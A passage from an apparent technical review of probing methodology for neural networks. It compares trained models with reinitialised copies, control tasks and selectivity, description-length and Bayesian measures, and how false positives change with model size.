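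Song and colleagues measured the geometry of untrained networks but did not measure probe accuracy. A collapsed network would probably be a weak baseline for part-of-speech tags and a stronger one for a document's topic. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTMs show that initial weights can also change accuracy. The natural choice for testing the training null is the initialisation that the trained model started from. If that is unknown, a researcher can try several initialisation scales and check whether the trained model beats the strongest set of copies, because beating only a set that has collapsed or turned to noise is weak evidence of learning.

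### When the trained model does not stand out

The test measures only how much training added to the score, so a layer may still contain the information even if the test doesn't reject the training null. A researcher can report this difference alongside the total score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a task whose answer is not linearly decodable from the tokens would contrast usefully with part-of-speech tagging. Modular addition is one candidate, since a linear output layer on a random transformer did no better than guessing on new pairs of numbers. A trained model that could add would therefore score well above its random copies. On part-of-speech tags, random networks can reach 97%, so a trained model can score only slightly higher.

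The test can also miss a real increment because there are too few copies. Parra trained 25 models with the GPT-2-small architecture, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. Three untrained copies served as the baseline. Parra then used ridge regression on each model's activations to predict four datasets of brain recordings from people reading or hearing English. The regression predicts brain data rather than labels, but the comparison with random weights has the same logic as in a probe test. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual recordings, averaged over all 12 layers so that no choice of layer could inflate it.

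Parra planned 12 tests, eight of which compared trained models with untrained ones. None of those eight was significant after Holm correction. The table shows the results for English on the two datasets where English had a clear advantage over code.

| Dataset | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | English minus untrained | 0.057 | 0.022 to 0.092 | 0.145 |
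| Pereira-243 | English minus code | 0.053 | 0.046 to 0.060 | 0.0000002 |
| Tuckute2024 | English minus untrained | 0.051 | 0.017 to 0.085 | 0.145 |
| Tuckute2024 | English minus code | 0.059 | 0.043 to 0.074 | 0.0008 |

On Pereira-243, the two differences are almost equal, but one interval is five times as wide as the other. Three copies give a poor estimate of how much untrained networks vary, and the test accounts for this with a wider interval. These p-values do not show that English training had no effect.

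Every English model scored higher than every untrained one on both datasets. A rank-based test still gives $p = 0.036$, because there are only 56 ways to choose which three of the eight models are untrained, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/56$. With seven untrained copies, the same perfect separation would give $p = 2/792 = 0.0025$, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. Reinitialised copies need no training, so it is easy to add more.

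The code models, by contrast, scored only 0.004 above the untrained copies on Pereira-243 and 0.007 below them on Tuckute2024. Without this comparison, their positive scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that learning to program makes a model more brain-like. On a fourth dataset, recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface, even the English models scored slightly below the untrained ones.

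Parra's results can also generalise to other runs of the same recipe, because the design includes five training runs per corpus. The basic reinitialisation test compares one trained model with 100 reinitialised copies, so its result applies only to that model, however small the p-value.

### When the trained model does stand out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this kind of test "a low bar". If the trained model scores higher than its reinitialised copies, training probably raised the score, but the reason may have little to do with the property the researcher's claim is about.

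Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 13 models that process images and text together. These models convert an image into tokens and pass them through the same layers as the words. When the activations for image and text become similar, researchers often conclude that the model is combining their content. Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 points, but one standard measure of similarity stayed high.

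Wang and colleagues then repeated the noise experiment on four of the models, this time with random weights. The similarity was between 0.745 and 0.987 in the trained versions and between 0.615 and 0.736 in the random ones, so training had raised the score even though there was no image content to combine. They attribute much of the effect to the trained layers pushing all their outputs in a few common directions, whatever the input.

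Ware's probes predicted word frequency better from trained GPT-2 models than from untrained ones. If another task's labels are correlated with word frequency, probes may do better on a trained model than on any randomly reinitialised copy, even if the model hasn't learned the property the labels are supposed to measure.

Comparison with a different null model can sometimes reveal such a false positive. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. In one analysis, Kendiukhov looked for loops and similar shapes in the arrangement of the model's gene vectors. The first comparison was with vectors whose values had been shuffled separately within each dimension. The real vectors had significantly more structure in 11 of 12 layers.

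Shuffling each dimension separately destroys every relationship between dimensions, so almost any organised set of vectors will look unusually structured by comparison. For a stricter comparison, Kendiukhov linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links for each gene. None of the 24 tests against this null was significant. Kendiukhov withdrew the claim about shapes but kept other findings that passed different controls, such as a separation between genes that regulate others and the genes they regulate.

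Neither null used random weights, which weakens the evidence for one of the remaining claims. The variation among scGPT's gene vectors becomes concentrated in fewer directions from layer to layer, and the effective number of directions falls from 23.6 at the first layer to 1.6 at the last. Shuffling the values within each dimension at the last layer raised this number to 28.9, and Kendiukhov concluded that the compression was learned rather than a product of the architecture. But shuffling would also undo compression caused by random layers, and Song and colleagues found that random layers can compress activations into a few directions. Running the same cells through reinitialised copies of scGPT would test the claim directly.

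## Controls that change the labels: control tasks, selectivity and description length

Instead of reinitialising the network, researchers can also replace the labels, to see how well the same probe does on a task the network cannot have learned. The best-known method is the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built one for part-of-speech tags and one for grammatical links between words.

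### One random tag per word

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data use 45 tags. For the control task, they draw one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and give it to every occurrence of that word. If they draw the past-tense verb tag for "cat", every "cat" in the training and test sentences is labeled a past-tense verb. They draw tags at roughly their frequencies in the real data, so that guessing works about equally well on both tasks.

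A probe can only solve this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Its best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Shuffling labels item by item differs from a control task because each occurrence of "cat" gets its own random label. This suits a label permutation test of whether a probe beats chance, but it cannot detect memorisation. A probe that only memorises a tag for each word scores well on real tags and at chance on shuffled ones. It still scores well on a control task, where every occurrence of a word has the same random tag.

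For grammatical links, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In "The cat sat", for example, "The" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sat". Because the answer is a word in the sentence and not a tag, the control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that score high on the real task and low on the control task.

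### Smaller probes memorise less

Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of a trained ELMo, with about 40,000 training sentences. For tags, they compared a linear probe with small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. For links, the simplest probe was bilinear, scoring each pair of words as $h_j^\top A h_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. The table gives accuracy in percent for the default probes, which had up to 1,000 hidden units, and for versions they restricted to improve selectivity.

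| Task | Probe | Default: real | Control | Selectivity | Restricted: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Tags | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
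| Links | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

All three default tag probes have practically the same accuracy on real tags, but the ones with hidden layers memorise random tags far better. In the probe with one hidden layer, cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 12.2 points on control tags. Most of that probe's capacity was therefore unnecessary for the real task.

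For links, a penalty on large weights was usually the best restriction, and the gains were smaller. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it did little for probes with hidden layers. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for tags but reduced accuracy on links too much.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of their default probes. The hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the hidden-layer probe combined separate signals for "plural" and "name" in ELMo's representations. If so, the category came partly from the probe.

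### Why an untrained network can be selective

Real tags follow regularities that random tags lack, and a probe can exploit some of them on an untrained network. Selectivity can therefore be positive even when the network has not learned the real task.

Suppose a probe has memorised the frequent words, which make up 60% of the test tokens. On control tags it gets all of these right, because each word has only one tag. On the other 40% it can only guess, and is right 15% of the time. Its control accuracy is

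$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 66\%$$

On real tags it gets only 90% of the frequent words right, because some of them have several tags. But the untrained network also mixes in neighbouring words, which give clues to a word's tag. Say that these clues let the probe tag 60% of the rare words correctly. Its real accuracy is then

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 78\%$$

Selectivity is 12 points, although the network has learned nothing. If the network did not mix in the neighbouring words, real accuracy would be $0.54 + 0.06 = 60\%$ and selectivity would be −6. Neighbours don't help with the control task, because a word's random tag doesn't depend on the words around it. Rare words also tend to be nouns and names, which gives the probe another clue on the real task but not on the control task.

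Hewitt and Liang also measured selectivity on a partly untrained network, an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. This is the random baseline that reached 97.1% in Stanford NLP's post. The table shows their part-of-speech results, with control accuracy calculated from the other two values.

| Network | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
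|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. Some of this must come from the trained embeddings, which ELMo builds from a word's letters. Words that end in "-ly" or "-ing" probably get similar vectors, and they often share real tags but not random ones. For links, selectivity on the same network was −4.3 with the bilinear probe and −9.0 with a hidden layer. Selectivity on an untrained network can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the task and the probe.

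With unlimited data and a perfect probe, selectivity could never be positive on a network that preserves word identity. The probe would solve the control task perfectly, and its accuracy on the real task could not exceed 100%. Positive selectivity therefore always reflects a limit on what the probe can memorise.

So selectivity cannot test the training null, which compares different networks on the same labels. Hewitt and Liang do compare networks. ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points better than the untrained LSTM on real tags, which alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower, so a linear probe has more trouble identifying individual words there and must get its accuracy on real tags from something else. They conclude that the layer encodes part of speech in a way the untrained LSTM does not. This is plausible, since training that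 groups similar words together would make it harder for a probe to give them arbitrary tags. However, the evidence for this conclusion comes from comparing the two networks, not from the layer's selectivity of 31.4 alone.

### The network also affects the control score

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) show why it is misleading to say, as Hewitt and Liang do, that only the probe itself can learn a control task. They tested GPT-2 with trained weights and with all its weights random, using logistic regression, a probe with hidden layers, and a method of their own that has no separate classifier. Their method puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence and has GPT-2 predict the tag as its next token, while GPT-2's own weights stay frozen.

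| GPT-2 | Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | Hidden layers | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the network's representations let it tell the words apart. With prompting, control accuracy falls from 74.48% on the trained network to 7.66% on the untrained one, and with the other two methods it falls by 13 and 24 points. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite, with memorisation easier on their untrained LSTM than on ELMo. That LSTM had trained embeddings and far fewer random layers than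 GPT-2, which may explain the difference.

The small positive selectivities on the random GPT-2 are weak evidence of anything. Always choosing the most common tag scores 12.58% on the real task but only 6.58% on the control task, because the random tags did not have the same frequencies as the real ones. That 6-point difference is larger than all three selectivities. None of these studies measured selectivity on a fully random network with matched tag frequencies.

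Li and colleagues prefer prompting because it learns so little on the random network. On three of their other four tasks, prompting the random network does no better than always choosing the most common label. But prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network. Its poor results on the random network suggest that prompting cannot learn the task by itself, but it might fail there only because random layers are hard to steer. On the trained GPT-2, where steering works, prompting memorised arbitrary tags well enough to score 74%, so a low score on random weights does not rule out memorisation on trained ones.

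### Description length

Accuracy at the end of training says nothing about how many examples the probe needed. Description length counts that as well. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains it with a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender knows the labels. If they share a probe that gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$, an efficient code for all $n$ labels has length

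$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

A confident and correct probe makes the code short. But the receiver does not start with the probe, so the code must also account for it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose the total code length as a measure for probing, which can be calculated in two ways.

The variational code includes the cost of describing the probe's weights. With a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights and a fitted distribution $\beta$, its length is

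$$L_{\text{var}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[\log_2 p(Y \mid H, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where $Y$ and $H$ are all the labels and activations. The KL term measures how far the fitted weights had to move from the prior, so memorising many arbitrary facts is expensive.

The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a small block of labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $K$ classes, $J$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the length is

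$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{J-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(Y_{j+1} \mid H_{j+1})$$

where $\theta_j$ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to $j$. A probe that needs thousands of examples pays for its early mistakes even if it ends up accurate.

The online code also gives a simple test of the chance null. Suppose the labels are independent and all $K$ classes are equally likely, so that each of the $K^n$ possible labellings has the same probability. A labelling whose code is $k$ bits shorter than the uncompressed length has probability at least $2^k K^{-n}$ under the code. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all labellings can save that much. For 1,000 coin-toss labels, a code of 995 bits or less therefore occurs by chance at most 3.1% of the time, however large the probe is. (Labels that come in groups break this guarantee, as they do with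 other tests.)

With real tags, the labels would compress on an untrained network too, because a probe can learn a dictionary of words and their tags from it. The code should still be longer than on a trained network, and Zhang and Bowman's results allow a rough estimate of the gap. If their probe trained on 1% of the data were used to predict the next 9%, and the one trained on 10% to predict the remaining 90%, the probes would get about 10.8% of all labels wrong on the first layer of the random LSTM, compared with 4.0% on the best trained language model. That is a ratio of 2.7, compared with 2.1 for the error rates with all the data (6.3% and 3.0%). This estimate counts mistakes instead of bits, but it shows how description length favors networks whose probes need fewer labels.

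Voita and Titov conclude that description length is more informative and stable than accuracy and avoids a manual search for a suitable probe. The measure is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes for its own probes. Description length does not include a comparison with an untrained network, so a short code on a trained network has to be compared with the code on an untrained one before anyone can attribute it to training.

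### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, leave the labels alone and change the activations instead. A control function $c$ removes some of the information in the activations, for example by replacing each word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. Let $T$ be the tag and $R$ the activations. The information gain is

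$$G = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits of uncertainty about the tag that the vector removes. A positive gain means that the full activations predict the tag better than the word alone.

But Pimentel and colleagues show that, with perfect probes, this no longer measures anything about the network. If $R$ preserves the whole sentence $S$ and $c(R)$ preserves the word $W$, the gain becomes

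$$I(T; S) - I(T; W) = I(T; S \mid W)$$

Suppose that 80% of the words in a text can only have one tag, and that the other 20% are equally likely to be nouns or verbs until the rest of the sentence shows which they are. The gain is then 0.2 bits per word. This is a property of the language, so a perfect probe would find the same gain in any network that preserves the sentence. That includes untrained transformers, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers give different texts different representations at initialisation.

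Real probes are imperfect, so their estimated gains can differ between trained and untrained networks, but an untrained network can still show a clear gain. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a random LSTM layer improved supertag accuracy by 14 points over a dictionary. Measured against a control function that keeps only the word, this kind of improvement would count as information gained from context.

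Changing the labels and changing the activations may seem like rival approaches, but Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two are equivalent when the control is random. The reason is easiest to see with complete randomisation. A probe's average loss, in bits, on the real task is

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \delta$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations and $\delta$ is the extra loss from the probe's imperfections. If the labels are random but keep their frequencies, the activations say nothing about them, and the loss is $H(T) + \delta'$. If the labels are real but the activations are noise, it is $H(T) + \delta''$. Subtracting the real loss from either one gives $I(T;R)$, apart from the probe's imperfections.

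Such controls therefore address the chance null, which is true exactly when $I(T;R)$ is zero. The equivalence does not hold for controls that keep word identity. A perfect probe could predict Hewitt and Liang's control tags for every word in its training data, and the activations of a network with random weights are not noise because they still depend on the text.

### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, look for a score that penalises unnecessary complexity automatically. They begin with a specification $P$ of the probe, such as its number of hidden layers and how strongly it favours small weights. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all the weights that this specification allows:

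$$p(Y \mid H, P) = \int p(Y \mid H, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

Evidence is low for a very simple probe, because none of its settings fit the labels, and for a very flexible one, because it spreads its probability over the many labellings it could fit. For each set of activations, Immer and colleagues pick the probe specification with the highest evidence and use that evidence as the score.

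The evidence is closely related to description length. The probability of all the labels is the product of the probabilities of each label given the ones before it, so $-\log_2$ of the evidence is the length of an online code with blocks of one label. The guarantee against chance must be adjusted when the researcher selects the best specification, since this is another case of reporting the best of many tests. Choosing the best of eight, for example, adds 3 bits to the code length.

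Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random vectors than for trained ones. They tested two kinds of random vector. The first was fresh noise for every token, and the best probe was always a linear one that apparently just predicted the most common label. The second, used for tasks on words and word pairs, was a fixed random vector for each word. It gave higher evidence than noise because a probe could learn each word's usual label. On two sentence tasks, trained vectors gave only slightly higher evidence than noise, so their probes may also have been predicting the most common label.

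They call it a "nonsensical result" when random representations do as well as trained ones, and blame overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain most of the results on untrained networks, because it raises scores on the training data, and the random LSTMs did well on held-out sentences. Neither kind of random vector is a substitute for an untrained network, because neither incorporates context. An untrained LSTM would probably score higher on evidence than a fixed vector per word on tasks where context helps, but its gap to a trained network hasn't been measured.

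### Keeping the nuisance structure

Hewitt and Liang's method needs labels for words that occur repeatedly. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages. They could not build one for news topics, because those labels apply to whole articles rather than to word types, so they used an untrained LSTM as the baseline. For names of people and places, which can span several words, they used reinitialised copies of the models they were probing.

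Two studies from 2026 adapt the idea to other kinds of data. Both identify token position as an irrelevant feature that could help the probe, keep its relationship with the labels, and randomise the rest.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that reason step by step before answering. They took the activations at one token of the reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. The probe's label was whether the second run gave the right answer. Activations from early tokens led to right answers more often than those from later tokens, so a probe could score well by detecting only a token's position in the reasoning.

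Their origin control gives each position one fixed random label, just as a control task does for each word. The within-position control shuffles the real labels at each position between questions, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. The table shows the average AUC over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
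|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recover position to some extent. But the within-position control shows that position predicts the real labels only weakly, so position cannot explain an AUC of around 0.8.

The within-position control is a better baseline than 0.5, but it isn't a calibrated significance test. Neighbouring tokens in one chain of reasoning probably have similar labels, and shuffling each position separately breaks up this grouping, so the shuffled scores may vary too little. This hardly matters when the gap is 0.28. It could matter for the weakest case, Qwen on questions about causation, where the AUC was 0.524 and the gap was only 0.042, less than the standard deviation of 0.053 between folds.

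*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) avoids this problem by moving whole sequences of labels at once. One task was to track how many brackets are open at each point in a string. Jiang gave each string the complete sequence of labels from another string, so the labels kept their order and their relationship with position but no longer matched the brackets.

There are 11 possible depths, so guessing uniformly at random would be right 9.1% of the time. Guessing from position alone could reach 24.2%, because few brackets are open at the start of a string and all of them must be closed by the end. Over ten shuffles and three training runs, the control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, depending on the layer and model, and the real probes reached 100%. Using 9.1% as the baseline would have credited the activations with 15 percentage points of accuracy that come from position alone.

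These controls still examine one network at a time, which is a limitation in Jiang's bracket task. The probe in that task estimates depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Random attention layers roughly average the tokens so far, which gives the probe much of the information it needs. A probe on an untrained transformer would therefore probably beat the shuffled control by a wide margin.

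For a harder property, Jiang controlled both the data and the network. The probe had to identify the type of the innermost open bracket (round or square, for example) when that bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier. A probe that only counted brackets got 75.5% right, against 50% for guessing. Jiang then matched the test examples so that counts and recent tokens gave no information about the type. On these examples, a probe on the second-to-last layer of a transformer trained to predict the bracket type reached 96.1% accuracy. When the same architecture was trained on the same strings to predict depth instead, the probe reached only 54.3%.

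## Comparisons across sizes and architectures: do false positives grow with scale?

No published study appears to report how often probes on untrained language models give significant results at different sizes or in different model families. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closest, with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, but it uses only one size of BERT and measures how the trained model ranks among the copies, not how many copies do better than chance. Theory answers part of the question, and the rest depends on indirect evidence, mostly from trained models or from methods other than probes.

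### More layers, more tests

A larger model usually has more layers, which means more tests, and a larger hidden size, which gives each probe more parameters. The table shows how both would affect probes trained on coin-toss labels in Pythia, a family of open models. The fourth column assumes one independent test per layer at the 5% level. The last column gives the probability that a linear probe can fit 2,000 random labels without error.

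| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of a perfect fit to random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 26% | practically 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 46% | practically 0 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 71% | 87% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 56% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 81% | 100% |

The chance of a false positive somewhere in the model rises from 26% with 6 layers to 81% with 32. It doesn't rise steadily with model size, because Pythia-1B has fewer layers than Pythia-410M. Depth also grows much more slowly than parameter count. Pythia-6.9B has 17 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third more layers. The real percentages will be lower than those in the table, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information.

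The accuracy of the best layer also grows slowly with the number of layers. With 400 held-out sentences and coin-toss labels, the best of 6 independent layers averages about 53.2%, and the best of 32 averages about 55.2%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analysed the same effect in scores that measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the networks are unrelated and the scores have mean $\mu$ and typical spread $\sigma$, the expected best score among $M$ pairs of layers is at most

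$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Gröger and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks made of pure noise. The best raw score was higher with 128 layers per network than with 2, and it still rose with depth when they corrected each pair of layers separately. It stopped rising when they repeated the search for the best pair in every shuffle, which is how a maximum-statistic test works.

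More layers therefore cause more false positives only when a study tests many layers without correcting for it.

### Width and Cover's theorem

A larger hidden size makes it easier to fit labels that mean nothing. Cover's theorem, from 1965, describes how much easier. Suppose $n$ points in $d$ dimensions have coin-toss labels, and no $d+1$ of the points lie on one hyperplane (a condition called general position). The probability that a linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly is

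$$P(\text{separable}) = 2^{-(n-1)} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. For 2,000 points, we expect about 1,000 heads, with a standard deviation of about 22. In 768 dimensions, a perfect fit is as unlikely as getting at most 768 heads, which is more than ten standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about $10^{-25}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit is certain, because 1,999 tosses can't produce more than 4,096 heads. The probability of a perfect fit is exactly one half when $n = 2(d+1)$.

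(Repeated words can break the assumption of general position. Two occurrences of "the" have the same embedding in Pythia, so at the embeddings no probe can give them different labels, however wide the model is.)

Training accuracy is therefore useless as evidence when the model is wide. A probe with 4,096 dimensions can reach 100% training accuracy on labels that came from coin tosses, and testing that accuracy against guessing would give a p-value of $2^{-2000}$. Regression probes have the same problem. When ordinary linear regression predicts pure noise from $d$ features on $n$ texts, the average $R^2$ on the training data is $d/(n-1)$. With 5,000 texts, that is 0.15 for 768 dimensions and 0.82 for 4,096.

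Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem. If the label of each held-out sentence is a separate coin toss, the probe has a 50% chance of predicting it correctly, regardless of what it learned in training or how many parameters it has. A binomial test on a single held-out set therefore keeps its 5% false positive rate at any width.

The effect of scale is less certain under cross-validation, because the folds depend on one another. Hai and Li found similar false positive rates on random noise with 64 and 768 features, but 768 dimensions is narrow for a current language model.

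### A scale trend that partly disappeared

Gröger and colleagues give an example of how width can create an apparent effect of scale. Earlier work had found that the activations of language models and image models become more similar as the models grow. One of the measures used was linear CKA, which compares two sets of activations. Like training accuracy, it is computed without held-out data. Its expected value for two unrelated networks is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so wider models look more alike.

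Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of language and image models with 1,024 captioned images. The ratio $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Uncorrected linear CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' performance ranking. The correlation fell to 0.45 after they calibrated the scores by shuffling which image went with which caption.

The result was different for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is $10/1{,}023$, or about 1%, at any width. The measure's correlation with performance stayed near 0.85 after calibration, so some of the convergence seems to be real.

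In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated test rejected the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time across the widths and sample sizes tested. This supports using permutation tests on wide activations, although the simulations involved similarity scores rather than probes.

### Shuffled labels in models from 90M to 32B

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) tested probes with shuffled labels on 13 trained models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. The probe predicts whether the documents accompanying a question contain one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. The three classes are equally common, so guessing is right a third of the time. The table shows six of the models.

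| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny | 90M | 0.69 | 0.328 ± 0.024 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B | 0.75 | 0.337 ± 0.005 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 0.82 | 0.335 ± 0.012 |
| Granite-3.1 | 8B | 0.88 | 0.333 ± 0.012 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 0.91 | 0.330 ± 0.009 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 32B | 0.90 | 0.328 ± 0.012 |

With shuffled labels, all 13 models averaged between 0.326 and 0.341, with no visible trend by model size. Pure guessing on the 1,435 test examples would have a standard deviation of 0.012, close to the average of 0.013 that Huq and colleagues report.

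This experiment used trained models, but that matters little for the chance null. A bigger limitation is that an average accuracy near chance doesn't guarantee a correct false positive rate, as Hai and Li's experiment showed. Shuffling the labels may also hide the effects of grouping. Each question appears in three versions that share much of their text, and shuffling the labels freely removes any relationship between the versions' labels.

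With the real labels, accuracy clearly rises with size. This could mean that larger models learn more about whether evidence is sufficient, but without untrained copies we can't tell how much of the rise comes from wider activations. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.356, so untrained networks might do badly on this task at every size.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) ran similar controls on seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It trained probes on random labels and on random embeddings at each layer. Neither control replaces the language model with an untrained one, so this study also doesn't show whether false positives on untrained models grow with scale.

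### Wider random networks as stronger baselines

Size could also affect interpretive false positives, because a wider random network may give a probe more useful features. Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's theorem as a reason to expect this. In one experiment, they multiplied each 300-dimensional trained word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions, and combined the vectors of each sentence. The mean score over ten tasks was 81.8, compared with 79.9 for a plain average of the original vectors. Accuracy at classifying question types rose from 81.5% to 88.8%.

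The extra dimensions alone can't explain the gain. If a sentence vector is an average, multiplying it by a matrix adds no information, and a linear probe could make the same predictions from the original average with different weights. Taking the maximum of each dimension over the sentence, or setting negative values to zero, can make new information available to the probe. The larger vectors may also make the probe easier to train.

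Wieting and Kiela conclude that a random baseline should have as many dimensions as the trained encoder. Comparing a 4,096-dimensional trained encoder with a 300-dimensional average gives the encoder an advantage unrelated to training. A reinitialised copy of the encoder avoids this problem because it has the same width.

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) trained only 106,000 of a transformer's 117 million parameters to sort small images into ten classes and froze the rest. The transformer got 68.2% right when its frozen weights came from pretraining on text and 61.7% when they were random. The study reports that capacity increased with model size. Training that many parameters goes beyond probing, but the strong result with random weights shows why each model size needs its own untrained baseline.

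The usual random initialisation complicates comparisons between sizes. GPT-2 by default draws weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at any width. A square matrix of these weights changes the length of a typical vector by a factor of about $0.02\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.55 for 768 dimensions and 1.28 for 4,096. Using the same default in a wider network can therefore make each layer's contribution larger relative to the embeddings. Song and colleagues found that modest changes in weight scale can turn a collapsed network into a noisy one, so an apparent effect of size might come from the initialisation.

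### Sparse autoencoders from 70M to 6.9B

The broadest comparison of trained and untrained language models across sizes used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

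| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original random weights | Pythia's original random weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Layers re-randomised | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
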